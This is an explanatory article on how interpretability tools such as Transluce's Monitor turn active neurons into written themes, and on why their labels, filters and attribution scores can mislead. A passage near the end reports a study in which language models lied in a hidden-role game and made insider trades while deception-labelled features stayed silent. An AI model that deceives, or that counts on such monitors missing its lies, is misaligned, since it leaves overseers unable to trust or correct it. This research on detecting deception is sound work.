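# Misleading summaries of active-neuron clusters in language model interfaces

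## How an interface turns active neurons into a written theme

Language models compute their answers through millions of intermediate numbers that a person can't interpret just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, and some of their tools describe the results in words. These tools collect the neurons that are most active on a prompt, group them by topic, and have a second language model write a short name for each group, which is then called a theme.

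Monitor, which the research lab Transluce released in October 2024, is such a tool. The user chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. Alongside the chat, Monitor lists the neurons active on the conversation, each with a one-line description, and a panel displays the themes. Someone who asks the model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger may find "September 11 attacks" among them. That phrase comes at the end of a series of steps, several of which rely on a language model's guess and all of which leave something out. The model may have been thinking about the attacks while it compared the two numbers, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that.

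### Neurons, labels and the other parts

Llama is a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which works on each position separately. A neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part. For every token, meaning a word or a piece of one, it outputs a single number, its activation. In Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Transluce's companion work on describing neurons, the activation of neuron $i$ in Llama has this form:

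$$\phi_i = \text{SiLU}(w_i^1 \cdot z) \times (w_i^2 \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers that enters the feed-forward part at that token, $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ are weights the model learned in training, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative values into numbers close to zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly active in either direction, and the two directions can mean different things.

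Researchers find out what a neuron responds to by running a large body of text through the model and keeping the excerpts, called exemplars, that activate it most strongly. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues show positive exemplars about skiing in the eastern Sierra and beer from the east coast, along with a timestamp five hours behind Greenwich. The negative exemplars mention Portland, Puget Sound and new homes in Kent, Washington. The neuron apparently has something to do with east and west.

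A label is a short description of what activates a neuron, written by a language model. The model reads the neuron's exemplars and proposes several candidates. Another model then tries to predict the neuron's activations from each candidate alone, and the correlation between its predictions and the real activations is the simulation score. The candidates can differ greatly. One neuron's exemplars included a shareholder notice in capitals, a Fedora bug report and an Italian text about black holes. Its candidate labels included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron seems to respond to spelling, which a reader skimming the exemplars for their subject matter would probably have missed.

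Many neurons don't fit a single label because they are polysemantic, meaning each one responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes this problem as widespread in large language models. The usual explanation, set out in Feldhus and Kopf's survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), is superposition: a model needs to store far more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons and reuses the same neuron in many combinations.

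One response is to stop looking at neurons. Researchers can train an extra network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the model's activations in a much larger set of units of which only a few are active at a time. Those units are features. They tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, and they get their labels in the same way, from exemplars. Most of what can go wrong with a panel of neurons can therefore go wrong with a panel of features too. (Choi and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any number computed from the model's internal state, neurons included.)

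The remaining terms describe what people do with labeled neurons. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Software can compare these lists to judge that "terrorist attacks" is closer to "hijacked planes" than to "gravity". Attribution is an estimate of how much a neuron's activation raised or lowered the probability of a chosen output token. To see the effect directly, a researcher can intervene by setting neurons to zero (ablation) or to chosen higher or lower values (steering), then looking at how the output changes.

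### From the prompt to the panel

The first step, labelling the neurons, happens before a user types anything. Transluce drew exemplars for every neuron in Llama from about a million chats and a ten-billion-token sample of web text, and had a language model write the labels. Each of the 458,752 neurons gets one label for its positive direction and one for its negative, so the database holds about 917,500 labels. Choi and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 for the whole model, which is affordable once but not for every prompt. Each label is a sentence describing the neuron's most extreme activations over a huge amount of text. It leaves out moderate activations, although Choi and colleagues say that the behaviors they wanted to understand sometimes depended on them.

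When the user sends a message, Monitor reads the activations on that text and ranks the neurons, either by how strongly they are active or by their attribution to some part of the answer. It starts with a number for every neuron at every token and keeps only the top of the list. Some of the many lower-ranked neurons it discards might matter together even if no single one does.

A filter then removes neurons that it classes as uninteresting, such as those that respond to commas, because users rarely need to see them. But whether a neuron is interesting depends on the question. A neuron that responds to decimal points is clutter in a conversation about history but could be the most relevant one on the list when the user has asked about 9.8 and 9.11. Any rule that determines which active neurons reach the summarizer or the user is a salience filter, including the ranking.

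Next, Monitor groups the surviving neurons by the meaning of their labels, which it compares through text embeddings. This step ignores most of what the model did. It can group neurons because their descriptions sound alike, even if they sit in distant layers, respond to different tokens and push the answer in opposite directions. It can also separate neurons that work closely together because the labelling model described them in different words. Neurons whose labels resemble no others don't end up in a group worth showing.

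A language model, the summarizer, then reads the labels in each group and writes a name for the group. The name can hide disagreements among the labels. If five labels mention terrorism, two mention dates in September and one mentions aircraft, a name like "September 11 attacks" fits them all, and a reader can't tell from it that the labels differed. The labels are also quite far removed from the user's conversation, because another language model wrote them months earlier about excerpts from other people's chats and web pages. The user's prompt determined which labels the summarizer received, but not their wording.

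Finally, the panel displays the name above the neurons. Labels with simulation scores of 0.3 and 0.9 can both contribute to this short name, which has no score of its own.

### Why anyone would build it this way

Without a summary, a user would have to read the neurons individually, and there are too many. A 50-token prompt produces almost 23 million activations in Llama-3.1-8B (458,752 neurons times 50). Nearly all of them differ from zero, so "active" has to mean something like "unusually strong". Even if only one in a thousand were worth reading, about 23,000 would remain. Transluce's founders complained in their launch letter that methods for understanding AI rely on significant manual labor from researchers, and a theme panel is meant to reduce that labor.

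Transluce anticipated that the summaries might mislead, so its interface lets users open a theme, see which neurons are in it, and trace each neuron back to its exemplars. This safeguard is worth copying in similar panels. A user who opens "September 11 attacks" and finds exemplars about school terms starting in September will know to distrust the name. But tracing a theme this way can't reveal neurons that the ranking or the filter removed, which might have supported a different interpretation. The safeguard also helps only the users who check the exemplars, and the panel exists because people don't have time to read them.

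Transluce claims only that Monitor shows which representations are active, and leaves it to the user to explain the model's behavior. The user, not the interface, makes the inference from "this theme is present" to "this is why the model answered as it did", although a short, confident phrase beside a wrong answer certainly encourages that inference.

### Earlier and later tools

Language models were naming clusters of neurons before Monitor existed. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They also embedded the explanations, clustered them, and asked GPT-4 to label each cluster (noted at the time by the programmer Simon Willison in a blog post with the same title). Monitor uses the same basic method, but it clusters the neurons active in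 one conversation, whereas OpenAI's clusters mapped the whole model. People can browse a map of the whole model, and they are unlikely to mistake one of its clusters for a thought.

A separate line of work, circuit tracing, follows which components led to a particular output and draws them as a graph. Its themes are called supernodes, and until recently researchers assembled them by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite a figure of one to two researcher-hours per graph. In 2026 several groups automated this work. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by which input tokens drive them and which possible output tokens they push up or down. Language models then describe the groups. Patel and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini the feature labels, the prompt and the most likely next tokens, and asked it to sort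 the labels into named supernodes. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. They call their method naive because it ignores each feature's layer and position and how the features influence one another.

ADAG, which comes partly from Transluce, addresses one of the weaknesses of Monitor's design. It should no longer group neurons that have similar labels but opposite effects. In the last step, a language model still condenses the descriptions for a human reader.

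Tools for browsing a whole model have also grown. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which arranges 36,864 features from one layer of a small model by the embeddings of their written explanations, so users can zoom from broad regions to single features. Neuronpedia, a public platform for this kind of data, offers a search over 50 million features and other directions inside models, and in November 2026 it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Neurons had been somewhat out of fashion, but in January 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues gave one reason to take them seriously again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders can.

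Monitor is now an old tool and probably no longer in active development. Transluce still features the code, a public repository called *observatory* (2024), on its GitHub page, but last updated it on 16 March 2026, while it was updating other projects as late as July. These dates don't show whether the hosted version still runs. The company Goodfire has withdrawn a comparable interface for Llama 3. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* now opens with a notice from February 2026 that the demo and its programming interface are deprecated. Monitor's design is worth studying whether or not the tool still runs, because newer methods, such as that of Patel and colleagues, also group units by their labels and have a language model name the groups.

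### Three claims that one theme can suggest

Suppose the panel displays "September 11 attacks". A reader could take at least three things from it.

The weakest claim is that certain neurons were unusually active on this text. Monitor measures this directly, so the claim is true unless the software has a bug. It is also not very informative, because it describes numbered units in a network and doesn't yet connect them to attacks.

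A stronger claim, about representation, is that the model has the concept of the September 11 attacks somewhere in its internal state while processing this prompt. The labels support this claim only if they are accurate for this prompt in particular. A polysemantic neuron might respond both to news about the attacks and to any "9" closely followed by an "11". Many of its exemplars could be about the attacks, and its label could score well, yet a question about decimals could activate it only because of the numbers. Several neurons with similar labels make the claim more plausible, but less so than one would expect from their number if they all share the same ambiguity.

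The claim that usually matters to people is that the model relied on the concept to produce its answer. Even perfect labels wouldn't establish this, because a label describes what makes a neuron active, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its neuron explanations gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the explanation would be the same either way. A concept can also be active without affecting the answer. For example, most people who read the digits 9 and 11 together will briefly think of the September 11 attacks, but they can still compare two decimals.

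To support a claim that the model uses a theme, researchers have to change the neurons and see how the answer changes. Without such a test, the theme only suggests where to look. Patel and colleagues ran this test on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where their method had found a supernode for the unstated middle step, Texas. Setting such supernodes to zero made the correct capital less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

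## Checking the neuron labels

Whether a theme shows what the model represents depends first on its labels. Transluce's labels score slightly better than a human expert's on the usual automatic test, but that test mostly measures whether a label predicts the text that activates a neuron most strongly. Someone reading a panel has to reason in the other direction, from a neuron that is active now to the chance that its label applies, and a label that scores well on the test can still be bad for this purpose.

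### How Transluce chose each label

Choi and colleagues cut their chats and web pages into excerpts of up to 95 tokens and divided the excerpts into three equal parts, one for writing the labels, one for choosing among them and one for checking the result. They labelled each neuron's positive and negative exemplars separately.

Choi and colleagues labelled the neurons with a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. They first had the original model write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the candidates that scored best. The fine-tuned model read 10 to 20 exemplars at a time, with double braces around the tokens that activated the neuron most, and wrote 25 candidate labels for each direction of every neuron.

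A second model, the simulator, tested the candidate labels. It was a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Choi and colleagues had trained to predict activations from a label, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each candidate, it made predictions on 25 excerpts from the second part of the data. Twenty were the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, and five were random. The random excerpts penalize broad labels, because given a label like "English text", the simulator would predict activity everywhere and do badly on them. The candidate with the highest simulation score became the label.

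A label could score best of 25 partly by luck. To check for this, Choi and colleagues rescored the labels of 100 neurons on the third part of the data. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.04 on average, so luck probably explains little of the result.

### What a score of 0.61 means

One of Transluce's researchers wrote labels by hand for the same kind of sample, 100 random neurons. The researcher spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, made three attempts on average and could see the simulation score after each attempt. The human labels scored 0.55 on average and the machine's scored 0.61, and the machine's label scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

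This comparison somewhat favors the machine, because the simulator had learned from machine-written labels. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted to make the predictions but didn't train for the task. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the machine's labels and 0.34 for the human's, and the machine did better on 65 of 100 neurons, fewer than before. The machine still seems about as good as an expert, but the scores clearly depend a lot on which model makes the predictions. Choi and colleagues expected some drop, since training improves a simulator's predictions. They also warn that a trained simulator can learn links between labels and activations that no person would see. Someone reading a panel hasn't had that training, so the lower score may better reflect how useful the labels are to them.

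The score itself is a Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's real activation at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the simulator's prediction, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over every token in the test excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the activations that the predictions account for, which is about 37% for a score of 0.61 and 14% for 0.38.

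A score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the label is right 61% of the time. It also doesn't give the chance that the label fits a new prompt, because four fifths of the test excerpts were chosen for activating the neuron strongly. The scores also vary widely around the average. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, their distribution has two separate peaks, so many labels there are much better or worse than the average suggests. A panel should at least show the score of each label it uses.

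### Strong activations and ordinary ones

The exemplars are very unusual excerpts. Each third of the data contains at least 330,000 excerpts, so the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly are at most the top 0.006%. The user's prompt may activate the neuron much less strongly.

The problem is worst when a tool ranks neurons by attribution. A moderate activation can have a large effect on the answer if the later layers are sensitive to it. Choi and colleagues note that highly attributed neurons can have activations outside the top percentile, and that their labels might not describe the text that produces such activations.

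Choi and colleagues also report finding "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They call this "misfiring" and suggest that superposition might cause it, in which case the neurons could help explain the model's mistakes. That's possible, but calling it misfiring assumes that the label is correct. The label might instead be wrong because the neuron has a second, regular function that never appears among its strongest exemplars. Ablating such neurons can show whether they affect an answer, but it can't establish what they respond to.

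More recently, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested Transluce's labels on somewhat weaker activations. It compared them with labels based mainly on a neuron's weights, which were written by searching for directions close to the weights that line up with small sets of related words. A judge model read an excerpt that activated the neuron and chose which of the two labels explained it better. The weight-based label won 63% to 69% of the time on excerpts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, and its lead was smaller on the top 100. Part of the lead may come from breadth, since each weight-based label merges dozens of separate findings about a neuron and so has more chances to match an excerpt. Even so, Transluce's labels compared worst with the weight-based ones just below the activation range they were written from, where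 an excerpt still activates the neuron strongly compared with everyday text.

### A stricter test of older labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that labels with high scores can be bad. It examined the labels that OpenAI had just published for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and the paper tested a random sample of 300 from that group. The model and the labelling method are now old, so the exact figures don't carry over to Llama, but the reasons for the failures mostly do.

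For each label, they built two sets of sentences. Every sentence in the first set contained a word or phrase that fit the label, such as "violet" or "magenta" for "color-related words". For the second set, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each passage fit the label. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

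On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the sentences that fit its label. Huang and colleagues call this figure precision, because they treat the label as a prediction that the neuron will fire. Of the sentences on which a neuron fired, 50% fit its label, which they call recall. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Recall is the relevant figure for a panel, because the panel starts from neurons that are already firing.

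Some of the mistakes had a pattern. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on drastic and enormous changes. Another, labelled "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and missed days of the week that didn't follow "on". Most off-label firing had no visible connection to the label, although the passages often had something else in common. Labels about spelling or other aspects of form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

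It may seem odd that labels this poor could score above 0.8. Huang and colleagues explain it with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly, and only a random excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the mistake. If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance of drawing at least one is

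$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, that is half a percent, so the label could get a perfect score 99.5% of the time while being wrong about one of its two years.

Transluce's score also relies on five random excerpts, so the same arithmetic applies to it. The arithmetic also applies to omissions, because if a neuron fires moderately on a second kind of text, that text won't be among the top 20 excerpts and will rarely be among the five random ones.

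Across the 300 labels, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. Every label in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range tends to hide a relationship, so simulation scores may still be useful. But a high cutoff wouldn't have removed the bad labels from a panel for GPT-2 XL.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could help find neurons that affect the output. They ran the model on prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model now gave the other country's capital. On most tasks, selecting neurons by their labels worked no better than selecting them at random, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that the labelled neurons carry the concepts in their labels. Neurons with labels about numbers did somewhat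 better than random ones. Selecting neurons by directly measuring which ones fired on the relevant words and not on others worked far better, and showed that the model did contain sets of hundreds of neurons that together influenced these answers.

### Whether agreement among labels is evidence

A theme arguably doesn't depend on any single label. If five active neurons all have labels about terrorism, it seems unlikely that all five labels are wrong, though how unlikely depends on what causes the errors.

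Suppose that when any of the five neurons fires, its label is wrong for that prompt half the time. If the errors are independent, all five labels will be wrong together in $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of cases, so agreement among them would be strong evidence. But if one surface property of the prompt, such as a 9 closely followed by an 11, activates all five neurons, their errors will coincide. The chance that all five labels are wrong can then approach 50%, which would make their agreement no stronger evidence than a single label.

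Most real groups probably fall in between, and even a small amount of shared error weakens the evidence. Suppose a common surface property sets off all five neurons in one case out of ten, and the rest of their errors are independent, with each neuron still off-label half the time overall. All five are then off-label together in about 12% of cases, nearly four times the independent figure. If the common property sets them off in one case out of five, the figure rises to 21%. The 3% figure for independent errors applies only to a single group. A panel that displayed 30 such groups, all independent, would have a 61% chance of including at least one in which every label was wrong.

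Labels within a group are likely to share errors, because the neurons are reacting to the same few tokens in the prompt and the same model wrote all the labels, using exemplars from the same body of text. For example, if several "days of the week" neurons also respond to "on" followed by a name, a question about something posted on Facebook could produce a coherent but wrong theme about the calendar.

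Huang and colleagues provide some direct evidence on groups of neurons. For each label, they picked the neurons whose labels were most similar to it and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to detect the concept it described. They did the same with neurons chosen at random from a layer.

| Neurons in the group | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
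|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them for their labels adds only 0.04. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the larger groups already include most of the relevant neurons. Another possibility is that information about a concept is spread so widely across a layer that a trained probe can recover it from almost any 16 neurons. Either way, a group's size is weak evidence that its labels are right. The absolute figures aren't very impressive either, since always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.67 on a test set where half the sentences fit the label. A panel also uses each label as given, without training a probe.

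The assumption that neurons are off-label half the time roughly matches the recall of 0.50 above, which Huang and colleagues measured on a test set they constructed. Recall could be much lower in ordinary use, because most concepts are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is about terrorism, and a neuron fires on 64% of those prompts and 1% of all others. In a thousand prompts, it would fire on-label 0.64 times and off-label about 10 times, so its label would fit only 6% of its activations. But recall could also be higher in a panel, because Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, whereas a panel lists only the strongest, for which labels tend to be more accurate. Anyone building a panel can check by sampling active neurons from real conversations and measuring how often their labels fit the text.

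### How good labels are now

Labels still leave a lot of neuron and feature behavior unexplained. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored Neuronpedia's labels for 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B and found an average simulation score of about 0.43. Versions of Llama that they trained to describe such features reached about 0.45. These scores aren't strictly comparable with Transluce's 0.61, because the units and simulator differ, but they suggest that labeling features instead of neurons hasn't solved the problem.

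Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested Transluce's own labels for 2,560 neurons. For each label, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. In 89.8% of cases, the first five produced higher activations on average. The result for GPT-2 XL was far worse, but it came from a harder test. In this one, a meaningless label would pass about half the time, and a label that mentioned only the Bible would pass even if the neuron also responded to a dozen other things.

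The same labels barely helped predict how a neuron affects the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned up the labelled neuron while the model wrote text, then did the same with two random neurons. A judge model used the label to pick which of the three sets of text came from turning up the labelled neuron. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

Their remedy is to write labels from the output side, using the words that a neuron makes more likely. One feature responded to text about bidding and competition, and what it promoted was the word "war". Either fact alone would give a misleading label, but together they suggest phrases like "bidding war". For Llama's neurons, labels written from the promoted words raised the judge's accuracy to 46%, though they were worse at predicting what activates the neuron (71%). Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did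 fairly well on both tests. An accuracy of 46% is still low, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues admit that the output test is noisy. Still, a panel could cheaply show the promoted words next to each label, and a user would then see when the two don't match. (ADAG goes further and builds its labels from attribution.)

*NeuronScope* tries to replace the single label with several. It has GPT-4o split a neuron's description into separate conditions, clusters these by meaning and refines a label for each cluster. In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it found between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron on average. That would make any one-line label badly incomplete, but the count is probably too high for a typical neuron. The average includes only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and some of the meanings overlap. For example, one neuron's three meanings were fields being accessed in code,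 programming keywords such as "Select", and function names with their parameters.

Giving a neuron more labels can also introduce contradictions. For a neuron that a Transluce-style label describes as responding to certain American college towns, *NeuronScope* gives one label about the word "Rolla", one about towns with notable institutions and one about any populated place in the world. These can't all accurately describe where the neuron stops firing. Refinement raised the labels' average simulation scores from 0.33 to 0.46 depending on the layer to 0.39 to 0.52, so a summarizer that received all of them would have more information, but the labels would still be rough guesses. The warning about single labels still applies, because frequently active neurons are the ones a user is likely to see in a panel.

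The wording of a label also depends partly on chance. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model label the same GPT-2 features five times, each time from a different sample of exemplars. One common method of writing prose labels produced identical wording 12.2% of the time, and another never did. The paper proposes a small formal language instead, in which a label can name an exact string, a word with its variants or a category such as colors, and can specify the context where the pattern applies. These labels were about as accurate as prose and were identical 33.6% of the time.

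Boggust and colleagues also gave labels to 24 AI experts and asked them to write phrases that would activate a feature and one that narrowly wouldn't. The formal labels worked at least as well as prose on 9 of 12 features. Prose sometimes misled people through details that the labelling model had added. One feature responded to "expected to", but its label also mentioned anticipation and future events, and a participant wrongly concluded that the phrase wouldn't activate the feature in a sentence about the phrase's meaning. A summarizer could easily make the same mistake and build a theme from such a detail. But the formal language doesn't fix polysemantic features, and for badly entangled ones it produces long, incoherent lists.

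### When an accurate label still misleads

A label can describe a feature correctly without revealing anything about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia, a family of open language models, with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained and randomized versions and had a language model label and score the features. The scores were similar in many settings, especially with larger models. They fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random code every time it appeared.

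Even a random network reacts to a given word fairly consistently, so one of its features can respond to a single word and have an accurate label. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, while the trained model's features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. This result concerns features rather than neurons and uses a different kind of label score, so it doesn't directly discredit Transluce's 0.61. But it is a reason to be careful with themes that only restate the prompt. For example, an accurate "number 11" label on a question about 9.11 may show only that the question contains an 11.

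A summary can also mislead by omitting a theme. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features fire on text that resembles their exemplars. For each feature of a Gemma model, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 exemplars and wrote 10 similar texts, and the researchers counted how many of these activated the feature. Most features fired reliably. But of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the texts doesn't seem to explain these failures. When people compared the texts that hadn't activated the feature with real exemplars, they rated 79% "indistinguishable", against 83% for other real exemplars.

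Those 82 features are only 6% of the well-labelled ones, which isn't alarming. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded features that rarely fire and features that often failed on shortened versions of their own exemplars, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The problem could well be more common among the excluded features.

An unreliable label would matter most for something like deception, where a user might be reassured by a panel that shows no active deception neurons. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a hidden-role game in which lying about one's team was the easiest way to win, and all of them lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only one related feature, about secrecy in interactions,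 fired reliably. The researchers also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama models. None of these changes stopped the lying, although steering a feature about bananas did keep the model from mentioning bananas.

The study is small and its authors call the findings preliminary. They had only a handful of trials for many models, and steering could have failed because of the features, the labels or the settings they used. Still, one simple explanation fits how labels are made. Exemplars for a "deception" label are likely to be texts that discuss deception, such as a story about a betrayal. A model lying about its team produces text about the game, which needn't mention deception.

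DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and compared the feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The overall patterns separated the two groups fairly clearly, although differences in the wording of the prompts might explain some of the separation. The features that differed most had labels like "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". Someone who saw a theme based on those labels would probably conclude only that the conversation was about finance.

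## Checking what was left out

A panel could mislead by what it leaves out, even if every label were accurate. Monitor's themes cover a tiny fraction of Llama's neurons, and a user can't tell from the themes alone whether the remaining neurons did almost nothing or almost everything. That depends on how Monitor ranks the neurons and which filters it then applies.

### Two rankings for two questions

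In activation mode, Monitor divides each neuron's activation by that neuron's $1 - 10^{-5}$ quantile, an extreme value it exceeds on only one token in 100,000. This makes neurons with very different scales comparable. A neuron at 1.6 with an extreme value of 2 scores 0.8, so it ranks above a neuron at 8 with an extreme value of 20, which scores 0.4. The ranking finds neurons that are unusually active relative to their own extreme values, without taking the model's answer into account.

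Attribution mode starts from the answer. The user picks an output token, and Monitor computes

$$\text{attribution} = e \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial e}$$

for each neuron, where $e$ is the neuron's activation and $z$ is the log-probability of the chosen token. The derivative gives the rate at which $z$ changes when $e$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by $e$ gives an estimate of how much $z$ would fall if the neuron were silent. This ranking finds the neurons that made the token more likely or, where the attribution is negative, less likely.

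The two modes can give different themes for the same prompt. Here are three invented neurons for the question about 9.8 and 9.11:

| Label | Activation | Extreme value | Derivative | Activation score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dates of terrorist attacks | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| comparisons of size | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| digits after a decimal point | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

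Activation mode ranks the attacks first, while attribution mode ranks them last. Neither ranking is wrong, but only the attribution ranking helps explain why the model answered as it did.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which describes Anthropic's method for graphing how features lead to an output, tested which scores predict the effect of ablating a feature. A feature's estimated influence on the output predicted this effect significantly better than its activation strength did. The influence score differs from Monitor's attribution because it also counts indirect paths through other features, but the result favors attribution mode for questions about causes. The drawback of attribution mode is that labels tend to be less reliable for highly attributed neurons.

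Attribution also depends on which token the user picks. Both possible answers start with a 9, so attribution to that first 9 can't explain why the model chose one number over the other. Even if the user picks a token where the answers differ, a neuron can score highly because it makes every number more likely. Researchers usually avoid this by attributing the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers, and a panel could offer the same option.

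### When the gradient misses a cause

The derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and removing a neuron is often a large change. Suppose that $z = \min(1, a + b)$ and that neurons $a$ and $b$ both output 1. Their sum is 2, so a small change to either neuron leaves $z$ at 1. Both derivatives are zero, so both attributions are zero and the panel shows neither neuron, even though removing both would reduce $z$ from 1 to 0.

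Removing only one of them also changes nothing, because the other reaches the cap on its own. An exact test that ablates neurons one at a time would therefore miss them too. The gradient can also fail when no other neuron can reach the cap. If $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, the attribution of $a$ is still zero, but removing $a$ takes $z$ to 0.

Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the derivative while scaling the activations up from zero. If it scales $a$ and $b$ up together, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each neuron gets 0.5 and the two attributions add up to the true effect. If it scales each neuron separately while the other stays at 1, both get zero again.

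Real models have backups of this kind. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) divides the connections in circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates, and finds that the OR gates typically link several backup paths. A theme panel based on gradients could miss a concept because the model represents it twice.

Monitor's use of log-probability causes another kind of saturation. When a model choosing between two tokens gives its answer a probability of 0.999, the derivative of $z$ with respect to the gap between the tokens' raw scores (their logits) is $1 - p$, or 0.001. A neuron that contributes 8 to this gap therefore gets an attribution of only 0.008. Removing it would lower the probability to about 0.25 and reduce $z$ by about 1.38, more than 170 times the estimate. In this simple case every attribution shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cutoff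 would empty the panel when the model is most confident. ADAG, the newer pipeline by Arora and colleagues, avoids this by attributing the sum of the top five logits and keeping neurons that account for at least 0.5% of it.

### How closely attribution tracks real changes

Most tests of gradient attribution compare it with activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt and measure the change in the output. Gradient attribution estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the derivative of the output with respect to the activation. Monitor uses the same formula, up to sign, with zero in place of the activation from the contrasting prompt.

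The results vary a lot. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the gradient estimate and real patching was 0.006, so the estimate is useless there. The paper's own method, also called RelP, reached 0.956 with about the same amount of computation. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, chosen to match what the step did on this input. In the example with the cap, the step turned 2 into 1, so the constant would be one half and each neuron would get 0.5. ADAG uses RelP instead of the plain gradient.

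*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with real effects in models including Llama-3.1-8B, the base version of Monitor's model. For the five attention heads with the largest real effects, the average error was about 20% of the range of real effects on identifying the recipient, 20% on comparing numbers and 53% on recalling facts. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded to the change, so looking at the component alone couldn't reveal it.

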